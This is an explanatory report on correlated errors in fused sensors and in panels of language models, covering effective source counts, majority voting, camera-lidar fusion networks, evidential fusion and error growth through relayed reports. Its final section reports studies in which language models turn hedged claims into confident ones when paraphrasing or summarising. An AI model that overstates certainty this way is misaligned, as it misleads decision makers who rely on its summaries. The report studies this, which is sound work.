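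In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available clues plus some personal noise. If two experts use identical weights, their opinions differ only because of the noise, and if the noise has a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, their opinions have a correlation of 0.8. Part of any such correlation is harmless, since good forecasters also agree because they follow the same truth. The calculations below use the correlation between errors, which can be much lower. Several language models that read the same ten documents are in much the same position as the managers.

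### What ten correlated sensors are worth

Let $n$ sensors measure the same quantity, each with an error variance of 1, and let any two of their errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average contains $n$ terms for the individual variances and $n(n-1)$ terms for the pairs:

$$\frac{n+n(n-1)\rho}{n^2}=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

More sensors reduce only the last term, so the variance never falls below $\rho$. The average of $m$ independent sensors has a variance of $1/m$. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of sources, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the dependent ones:

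$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For a positive correlation, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this equivalence and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent sensors:

| Sensors | Stated variance | Actual variance | Effective number | How often the stated 95% interval covers the truth |
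|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 69% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3.3 | 28% |

With ten sensors, the stated interval extends 0.62 to either side of the estimate, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.61. Going from ten sensors to 100 hardly improves the estimate and makes the stated interval much less reliable.

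*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives a true ratio of variances only when the sensors' error variances are equal. If they differ, fusing can be worse than using the better sensor alone. The earlier sensors with variances of 1 and 4 had a stated fused variance of 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the actual fused variance is 1.12, which is higher than the better sensor's variance of 1. The best possible combination at that correlation gives the weaker sensor no weight.

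Correlated errors also weaken yes-or-no reports. Suppose the two observers at the bridge, each right 80% of the time, did not copy from each other but looked through the same fog, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The probability that both are right is $0.64+0.3\times0.16$, or 0.688, and the probability that both are wrong is $0.04+0.3\times0.16$, or 0.088. Two matching reports then have a likelihood ratio of 7.8 instead of 16, which raises an even prior to 0.89 instead of 0.94. The convoy needed more than 0.9, so any error correlation above about 0.22 would keep it waiting.

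### Noise that changes and bias that stays

A shared error can vary between occasions, like the effect of weather, or stay constant, like the offset from a misaligned map. Analysts can't tell which kind it is from a single set of readings, but the effects of the two kinds diverge greatly over time.

Suppose the ten sensors with a correlation of 0.3 measure a fixed quantity on 100 days. If the shared part of the error is new each day, the average of all 1,000 readings has a variance of 0.37/100, or 0.0037. If the shared part is instead a constant offset of 0.55, whose square is 0.30, the average squared error is 0.37 after the first day and only falls to 0.30 after 100 days. Software that treats all the readings as independent calculates a variance of 0.001 in both cases, which is too small by a factor of almost 4 if the shared error changes daily and 300 if it is constant.

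In general, for $n$ readings with a constant bias $b$ and independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Many errors fall between the two cases. A clock drifts over hours and a fog bank can last all morning, so a hundred readings taken in one minute may share nearly the same error and count as only one independent sample.

An engineer can allow for shared noise by including a known correlation in the covariance or by using covariance intersection, but neither method removes a shared bias. Finding that bias requires a reference that doesn't share it, such as a surveyed landmark or another type of sensor. Comparing the biased sensors with one another won't reveal it, because subtracting one reading from another cancels the shared bias.

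A falsehood that a language model has learned behaves more like a bias than like noise. Asking the model the same question a hundred times averages out the randomness in its wording but does not remove the falsehood. Asking a different model helps only if that model did not learn the same falsehood.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much the same web pages and books and rarely let outsiders inspect this data, so researchers mostly look for shared errors in the models' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same answer.

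Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

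On HuggingFace, the agreement rate between two models was 7 percentage points higher if they shared a developer and 8 points higher if they shared an architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes were more alike. For two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 74% agreement.

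Some of this agreement comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would agree more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The cause makes little difference to a user, because a second model that gives the same wrong answer adds no protection. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A model that checks another model's briefing can miss errors for the same reason.

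The effective number of independent votes depends on how often models are wrong together, which their agreement on wrong answers doesn't show. Kohli (2026) measured these shared errors directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

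All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. With the same error rates but independent errors, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of independent models, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.9.

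Some sentence pairs have two reasonable readings, so the human majority isn't always a firm standard. But on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Using models from different developers hardly helped. The error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

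Measuring the correlation between models' answers instead of their errors can exaggerate how much error they share. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent models. But accurate models agree because they are right, so that estimate partly counts accuracy as dependence.

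In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

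Some of the hardest questions required information that all the models lacked. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues place after the models' training. Adding a sixteenth model would not have supplied either document. The models also tended to choose a concrete option when the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above".

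The fifteen models had an average accuracy of 75%. If their errors were independent, a simple majority vote would be correct about 98% of the time, so the weakness of individual models alone can't explain the vote's result.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Models' writing may be a better guide to their independence than their developers' names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of responses with ordinary data-compression software. Two texts share many patterns if they take up little more space when compressed together than one of them does alone. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the characters scrambled and subtracted the similarity that remained, since it came only from using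 the same characters.

They then measured how much more often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks than would be expected from the models' error rates and how tempting each question's wrong options were. This correction addresses the main weakness in Kim and colleagues' baseline. On all ten benchmarks, models shared fewer failures when their writing differed more. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures averaged −0.22, after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was −0.34.

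These relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in rank, so a buyer who chose two models on this basis would often be disappointed. The most dissimilar pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou inferred diversity from the responses and did not compare training data, so the result can't show that different training makes failures more independent. They also left open whether a group of dissimilar models would give better answers.

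### When voting still helps

The case for voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to language models and reports that errors within mixed committees were correlated weakly enough for voting to work in practice. It also proves that a slight change in a question's wording won't change the vote as long as a majority of the models keep giving the same answer. This consistency is useful, but a committee would be just as consistent if its models shared a false belief.

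How much independence a vote needs can be worked out from a theorem in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). In its model, each voter's chance of error on a question depends on a hidden factor that affects all the voters and on private noise. With endless voters the noise averages out, and the majority is wrong whenever the hidden factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If every voter has accuracy $\alpha$ and the hidden scores that determine their errors have correlation $r$, the vote's error rate can't fall below

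$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt r}\right)$$

For voters who are each right 80% of the time, this gives the following limits:

| Correlation between two voters' errors | Correlation $r$ of the hidden scores | Lowest possible error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 15% |
| 0.56 | 0.8 | 17% |

A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, so voting reduces errors in every row, but only slightly in the last two. Even with unlimited voters, halving the error rate requires an error correlation below about 0.25. Kohli's panel had correlations between 0.33 and 0.46 across its tasks and prompts.

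Whether voting helps also depends on what it is compared with. The Colombian vote scored below the best model, but it beat eleven of the fifteen models and was 10 percentage points above the average of all fifteen. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. Kohli's results are similar. On the sentence pairs, the panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best model and 67.5% for the average model. On two of the other tasks, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

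*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined many small groups of models on two benchmarks. In every group, some member was right on questions that the best member missed, yet a majority vote of three models beat the best one in only 10% of the groups. Picking the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy. When the researchers instead picked it on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in still only 19% of the groups.

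Voting works better when the models are about equally accurate. In a simulation in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), two equally good models shared 24 votes on each question. Giving one of them 18 votes and the other 6 raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points over the first model alone. The gain shrank as the gap in accuracy widened, because the weaker model's votes increasingly overturned correct answers. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) finds that pooling experts helps most when they are numerous, individually inaccurate and weakly correlated. Current models are individually quite accurate on many tasks, which leaves less room for voting to improve accuracy.

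The result of a vote also depends on how many possible answers there are and how the wrong votes are spread among them. Suppose six of fifteen models choose the right option out of four. The right answer wins if the other nine split evenly among the three wrong options, giving each three votes, but loses nine to six if they all choose the same one. Voting therefore works better on questions where wrong answers scatter, as slips in arithmetic often do, than on legal questions with one tempting wrong option.

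In Kohli's tests, more elaborate ways of counting votes did little to offset the correlation between the models' errors. Weighting each model by its accuracy, or estimating the models' error patterns from their answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. Weighting by the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would make the nine models equivalent to 3.5 independent voters, so adding one model that fails differently can help more than adding several that fail alike.

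A panel can also help an analyst decide what to check, even when its vote is no better than the best model's answer. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63% when any dissented. The analyst could send the disputed answers to a person and accept the unanimous ones, expecting 91% of them to be right instead of the 99.98% that independent errors would imply. Those percentages hold only for that task and panel. Measuring them for another panel requires questions with known answers. In Kohli's data, about 200 questions were enough for a stable effective number.

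## Neural networks that fuse camera, radar and lidar

Most recent networks that fuse a car's camera, radar and lidar merge the data before detecting objects from any single sensor, so a user sees only the combined result and can't tell when the sensors disagree. With a panel of language models, an analyst can at least compare the separate votes.

### Where the sensors meet

Designs differ mainly in how early they merge the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early, mid-level and late fusion. Early fusion joins raw measurements, for instance by adding radar data to an image as an extra channel. Mid-level fusion, also called feature-level fusion, gives each sensor its own network and then merges the features, which are the numbers a network uses to encode what it has picked up at each location. Late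 fusion keeps the sensors apart until near the output and often combines finished predictions. If those predictions are boxes around objects, the software has to match them explicitly, as a tracker does, and an engineer can look up which ones it joined. Feature-level fusion, the most common choice in recent models, has no explicit matching step.

*CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical feature-level network, in which each sensor has an encoder. The camera encoder turns each picture into a coarse map of features. The lidar encoder divides the space around the car into small boxes and summarises the laser points in each. The radar encoder divides the space into vertical columns instead and summarises the radar points in each, keeping the measured speeds.

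The network then projects all three sets of features onto one grid of the scene seen from above. For lidar, which measures distance, this mostly means flattening the height. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so many networks estimate its depth. They then use the calibration, which records the camera's position and angle relative to the lidar, to find the grid cell where the pixel's features belong.

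Next, the network merges the features in each cell. Simple designs stack them and pass them through further layers, while others compute a weight for each sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, add a weighting layer to existing camera–lidar detectors. It gives the camera the weight

$$\alpha_C=\frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_L}},\qquad s_m=\mathbf w_m^{\top}F_m+\lambda\log S_m$$

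and the lidar the rest. Here $F_m$ stands for sensor $m$'s features in the cell and $S_m$ for the share of objects that this sensor usually detects at such a place. Training sets $\mathbf w_m$ and $\lambda$. If the features favour neither sensor, $\lambda$ is 1, and the camera usually detects 50% of objects there and the lidar 80%, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62. Finally, a detection head reads the merged grid and outputs boxes, each with a class, such as car or cyclist, and a score between 0 and 1.

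Association depends largely on the grid, and no step checks whether a laser return and an image patch come from the same car. If the network estimates a pedestrian's depth wrongly, it may place the pedestrian's image features in the grid cells of a parked van, and it computes no distance $D$ or match probability $\beta$ that would show the match was doubtful.

The weights also measure only the sensors' relative reliability. If both sensors usually detect 90% of objects, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the same happens if both usually detect only 10%. Inverse-variance weighting also uses its inputs to calculate a variance for the fused estimate, but this network has no equivalent step. Its output score can't serve as that variance, because it expresses how strongly the features indicate a car, not how far off the car's position may be. A tracker that receives a box with a score of 0.9 still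 needs a position variance from another source before it can combine the box with other measurements.

### What each sensor misses

The right weight for each sensor varies a lot between places and objects. Cao and colleagues ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%. The share that only the camera detector found was 16.8% for traffic cones but just 2.9% for trucks, so a network that always favours lidar will tend to miss small objects.

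The same figures show that the camera and lidar detectors missed the same objects more often than chance would predict. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector 39.8%. Both missed 31% of objects, compared with the 21% expected if their misses were independent. Distance explains part of the gap, since far objects are hard for both sensors. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects, compared with an expected 2.9%.

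Cao and colleagues fed a map of these reliabilities into four fusion detectors and raised their mean average precision by up to 1.3 points. This accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false objects. The gain is small, but an engineer can inspect the map before anyone drives the car, which isn't possible with weights inside a network.

### How one bad sensor spoils a good one

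Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, cut off the lidar data to several published networks but kept the cameras. The score of BEVFusion, a widely used design that stacks the features of both sensors, fell from 66.9 to 0.0. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same dataset, so the images still held usable information. But with the lidar features at zero, the merged grid was unlike anything in the training data, and the later layers could no longer use the camera features. Losing all the cameras lowered the score only to 56.2.

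Weather that affects both sensors can also make fusion worse than lidar alone. In clear conditions, the lidar-only detector CenterPoint scored more than ten points below seven fusion networks. In simulated snow at the second-highest severity, it scored 11.9, while the seven scored between 6.4 and 7.6. In the heaviest simulated rain, four of the seven fusion networks scored below CenterPoint.

The reliance on lidar develops in training, because lidar locates objects so well that the camera encoder has little pressure to improve. *UBD-Bench* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by freezing the camera part of a network trained on both sensors and training a new decoder to detect objects from its output alone. It did the same with the camera part of a network trained only on images. For the fusion network CMT, the camera part scored 36.4 points after image-only training and 10.5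 after joint training. The lidar part hardly changed, at 61.6 and 61.9. All ten models tested had a weaker camera part after joint training, though in one the loss was only about a point. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this, because the combined network usually still beats either sensor alone.

Liu and colleagues then trained the joint networks to imitate the camera features of image-only networks. This improved both the camera part and the whole network on all four driving tasks they tried.

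Another remedy is to remove one sensor at random during training. CMT's developers do this, and Zhang and colleagues found that CMT still scored 37.8 without lidar. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for its camera part. They may have trained CMT differently, or their new decoder may have used the features less well than CMT's own. For BEVFusion, random removal raised the score without lidar only to 12.1 and lowered the score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues got 32.8 without lidar and 68.3 with both sensors by first training a camera pathway alone, then teaching the network to mix in lidar. For detectors already in use, *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small module that corrects the merged grid before the detection head reads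 it. The module raised the score by 4.4 points in low light but by only 1.2 when cameras failed.

The camera can be the dominant sensor in networks that combine it with radar, whose returns are much sparser than lidar's. Zhou and colleagues tested five such networks. Strong vertical motion blur cut the detection score of one, CRN, by a quarter and raised the average depth error of another about fivefold. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's score by only 3%. Zhou and colleagues' partial explanation for this resilience is that such detectors commonly propose objects from the image and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter would presumably also discard correct radar points from an object the camera missed.

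### Drifting calibration

Fusion can produce errors even when the camera and lidar both work perfectly. Every camera–lidar pipeline assumes that its calibration is correct, as *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) points out, but a knock can turn a camera slightly. A 1-degree turn shifts the features of an object 50 metres away by 0.9 metres to the side. A 5-degree turn shifts them by 4.4 metres, enough to put a car in the next lane. Neither sensor's data look faulty alone, so the error appears only when the network combines them.

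Small misalignments are also harder to detect. *FlowCalib* (2026) presents a program that uses the apparent motion of the scene to detect a misaligned lidar. It was right 90% of the time for misalignments of 2 to 5 degrees, but 74% of the time for those of 0.5 to 2 degrees.

### Fusion against lidar alone

The fairest way to test a second sensor is to compare a fusion network with a lidar-only version of itself. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for its own network and three earlier ones. Each network assigns every laser point to a class and, for things like cars, to an individual object. The score, panoptic quality, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds the right objects and outlines them accurately.

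| Network | Lidar only | Both sensors | Camera lost | Night, lidar only | Night, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

With a working camera, fusion added 3 to 6 points. Without it, the three earlier networks scored 4 to 5 points lower than their lidar-only versions, even though Mohan and colleagues had retrained them with images removed at random. For the night test, they trained every network only on daytime scenes. The cameras still worked, but with dark images the three earlier networks scored 2 to 3 points lower than with no camera. That test has only 15 scenes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

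Calibration drift did more harm. When the calibration was rotated by 5 degrees, IAL lost 8.3 points and fell to about 72, which is 5 points below its lidar-only version. In one scene with drift, it merged two trucks into a single object. UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points but stayed slightly above its lidar-only score. Mohan (2026) reports in *Perception Beyond the Visible* that leading networks lose 5 to 16 points from sensor failure and drift.

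UP-Fuse reduces the influence of degraded camera images by learning to estimate how much their features have changed. During training, each image passes through a frozen encoder twice, once intact and once with added fog, blur, darkness or a complete blackout. The distance $d$ between the two sets of features measures the change at each location, and a small network learns to predict $d$ from the degraded features alone. After training, UP-Fuse uses the predicted $d$ to multiply the camera features by $e^{-d}$ before adding them to the lidar features. A predicted distance of 0 leaves the camera features unchanged, and a distance of 3 shrinks them by 95%.

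A camera failure is nearly harmless to UP-Fuse, but a lidar-only network can still do better. With the camera lost, UP-Fuse scores 73.7, while IAL's lidar-only version scores 77.0. The lidar-only version also scores higher at night. A car that could reliably detect a failed camera would therefore do better to switch to the best lidar-only network. Mohan and colleagues note that UP-Fuse doesn't model severe lidar faults. It uses lidar distances to place the image features, so a lidar fault could corrupt both the lidar and image features.

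### Reliability gates and their blind spots

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reliability gate improves driving in a simulator. Their network predicts a variance for each location in each sensor's data. Training ties this variance to the severity of simulated damage, such as mud on the lens or a blocked sector of the lidar. The network scales down locations with high variance and shifts weight towards the sensor with more reliable locations.

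The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. With a damaged camera, the gated network scored 42.6. TransFuser, whose learned attention doesn't depend on the quality of the input, scored 32.1. A network that always gave the two sensors equal weight scored 14.7, below the 18.4 of a network that used only the damaged camera. The difference between those two scores is within the variation between runs, but the equal-weight network got no benefit from its undamaged lidar.

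The predicted variance rose at least threefold for twelve of thirteen kinds of damage, but only by a factor of 1.1 for a shift in the camera's colours. The tests don't show whether that shift also affects the driving. A more serious problem arose when both sensors were damaged. The lidar's variance rose faster than the camera's, so the camera's weight went up, because the weights depend only on the relative size of the two variances. The network separately outputs its overall uncertainty about the planned path, which can rise when both sensors are bad, but a safety controller has to act on it.

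Gate values are also easy to misread as probabilities that a sensor is working. In the network by Zhang and colleagues, one coefficient sets how much of the image features comes from a pathway guided by lidar. The coefficient averages 0.81 with healthy lidar and still averages 0.49 with no lidar data. Zhang and colleagues state that it is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability.

CRUISE measures uncertainty by the distance between the current features and the nearest ones stored from training. A dirty lens produces a large distance, but so does a good picture of an unfamiliar scene. Wang and colleagues therefore pass the estimate to a vision-language model, which also takes the scene's context into account. With damaged sensors, this improved accuracy by 1.6% to 4.3% over the best competing uncertainty method.

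### Evidential fusion

Evidential networks report how much evidence they have as well as which class it favours. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ of zero or more, which gives a belief $b_k$ in that class and a remaining uncertainty $u$:

$$S=K+\sum_k e_k,\qquad b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

With two classes and 18 units of evidence for "drone", the belief in a drone is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1.

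Dempster's rule, from Dempster–Shafer theory, is the classic way to combine such opinions. It multiplies the two sources' beliefs, discards the products of contradictory beliefs, and scales up the rest to add up to 1. When the sources conflict strongly, the result can be absurd. Suppose a camera gives 0.99 to "drone" and 0.01 to "balloon", and a thermal sensor gives 0.99 to "bird" and 0.01 to "balloon". The two overlap only on "balloon", where the product is 0.0001. Scaling raises the belief in a balloon to 1, although each sensor gave it only 0.01.

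Leaving some uncertainty in each opinion avoids that outcome, but the rule still hides the conflict. Let each sensor give 0.98 to its preferred class and 0.01 to "balloon", and leave 0.01 uncertain:

| Rule | Drone | Bird | Balloon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Averaging | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Discounting, then averaging | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.98 |

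Dempster's rule halves the uncertainty even though the sensors contradict each other. It also assumes that the sources are independent, but two sensors pointed at the same scene are not. Averaging suits dependent sources but leaves the uncertainty at 0.01. Discounted belief fusion adds up the products of the sensors' contradictory beliefs, here 0.98, then multiplies every belief by 1 minus that sum. Of the three rules, only this one shows that the two sensors together leave the answer almost entirely uncertain.

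Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, tested discounting on 318 pairs of colour and thermal videos of drones. Fusion improved tracking accuracy from about 0.60 with either sensor alone to 0.67, but discounting made no difference because the measured conflict was practically zero in every frame. A drone was in view at least 94% of the time, so the sensors mostly agreed. When one sensor found nothing, the software recorded complete ignorance, which doesn't conflict with a detection, instead of evidence that there was no drone. The study therefore can't show which rule handles conflict best.

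It does show how much the fused confidence is worth:

| Test videos | Thermal | Colour | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.082 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Chance that a wrong decision ranks as less certain than a right one | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| Share of drone-free frames recognised as such | 89% | 94% | 69% |

The fused confidence is as well calibrated as that of the better single sensor, but it separates wrong decisions from right ones slightly less well. The larger problem is that fusion falsely reported a drone in 31% of the frames without one. The calibration error barely reflects this because frames with a drone outnumber the others by 73 to 1. A program that reported a drone in every frame with complete confidence would have a calibration error of 0.014, lower than any in the table.

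The class uncertainty was also a poor guide to misplaced boxes. In the validation videos, it was higher for a badly placed box than for a well-placed one 63% of the time. Suttorp and colleagues had trained a separate output to predict the variance of the box's position, and this was higher for the badly placed box 74% of the time. With thermal images alone, however, the figure was only 56%, little better than guessing, so such an output needs testing for each sensor.

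### Cars that share what they detect

Vehicles that cooperate by radio must also choose when to merge their sensor data. They can send raw data, features or bounding boxes. Features need less bandwidth than raw data, but *SimBEV2X* (2026) explains that accuracy drops sharply unless both cars use the same encoder. Bounding boxes work between cars with different sensors and software.

An error in a car's own position always has the same effect as calibration drift. In the highway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, satellite positioning error alone made a car detect, on average, one more object than it did without errors. *Fusion or Confusion?* reports ghost objects even when the shared data are accurate, so the fusion step must create some of them. In *V2U4Real* (2026), a dataset of real recordings from ground vehicles working with drones, positioning noise was the main cause of misaligned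 boxes.

*SimBEV2X* reports that feature sharing is the most accurate method overall, but position errors can change the ranking. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) compares the methods under such errors. In runs without a safety violation, average precision was 0.57 for shared boxes, 0.45 for raw data, and 0.43 and 0.49 for two feature-sharing networks. In runs with a violation, it was 0.45 for boxes and 0.34 to 0.37 for the others. Boxes may do better because the receiving car can still reject a misplaced box, whereas misplaced features have already mixed with the car's own.

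## How an error grows between the first report and the briefing

A written report goes through many steps before it reaches a decision maker. Software assigns it a location, other organisations relay it, a language model summarises it, and an agent's memory may store the summary. Each step can introduce a small error, and the next step usually treats the result as correct.

### One report about one bridge

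After a flood, an emergency manager needs to know whether a bridge is impassable. In earlier floods of this size, one bridge in five was impassable, so the prior probability is 0.2, or odds of 0.25. A volunteer reports by phone that the bridge is impassable. Volunteers are right 80% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that this one was at a different bridge, and half of all reports about other bridges are "impassable".

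These error rates are the same as for the two observers who might have meant a different bridge, so the report's likelihood ratio is again $0.71/0.29$, or 2.45. The report raises the odds that the bridge is closed to $0.25\times2.45$, or 0.61, and the probability to $0.61/1.61$, or 0.38, so the bridge is still more likely to be open.

Suppose the software drops the doubt about which bridge it was. The likelihood ratio becomes 4 and the probability 0.50. The volunteer's call reaches the system only through a police log, a news site and a rescue service's feed. If the software counts these three relays as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times. It then marks the bridge as closed on a shared map, a neighbouring agency copies the map into a bulletin, and the software counts the bulletin as a fourth report.

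| What the software does | Odds that the bridge is impassable | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for doubt about which bridge | $0.25\times2.45=0.61$ | 0.38 |
| Ignores that doubt | $0.25\times4=1$ | 0.50 |
| Counts three relays as independent | $0.25\times4^3=16$ | 0.94 |
| Counts its own conclusion as a further report | $0.25\times4^4=64$ | 0.98 |

The evidence in every row is the same phone call, so the correct probability is always 0.38. Counting the call repeatedly causes most of the error, and it also compounds the earlier mistake of dropping the doubt about the bridge. If the software had kept that doubt but still counted the call four times, it would have reached odds of $0.25\times2.45^4$, or about 9, which is a probability of 0.90.

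The error changes the manager's decision in the third row. Suppose that choosing the wrong route delays a relief convoy by five hours, whichever route it is, and that sending someone to look first delays it by one hour. At 0.38 or 0.50, guessing would cause an average delay of about two hours or more, so looking first is better. At 0.94, the expected delay from taking the detour appears to be 0.3 hours, and looking first seems a waste of time. The real expected delay from the detour is $0.62\times5$, or 3.1 hours.

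### Hedges that disappear in summaries

Dropping a single word can cause the first error. If the volunteer said "possibly the north bridge" and the summary has only "the north bridge", later steps have no record of the doubt and cannot allow for it.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They asked five language models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model compare the certainty of the two versions without labels showing which was the original. That model's judgments were closer to the average human reader's than a typical reader's were, though readers agreed only weakly among themselves. In one case, a radiologist had named chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

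When the models rewrote scientific findings as news, they changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. When they paraphrased radiology sentences, they changed it in 24% to 38%. Most models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the medical texts. Human journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals only 24% of the time, but the journalists wrote under different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

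Longer chains can make this worse. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. An independent 20% risk at each step would have given 67%, so some sentences seem to keep their hedges fairly well. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so even a short chain can do most of the harm.

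Larger models do not reliably preserve the certainty of the original text. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of news rewrites, compared with 75% for Haiku, but the two were almost equal on radiology sentences. OpenAI's largest model in the test did no better than its smallest on news, though it changed fewer radiology sentences (19% against 26%). Certainty changed less often in whole documents than in single sentences, affecting 15% to 25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. However, Belem and colleagues have not validated the whole-document measurement against human readers.

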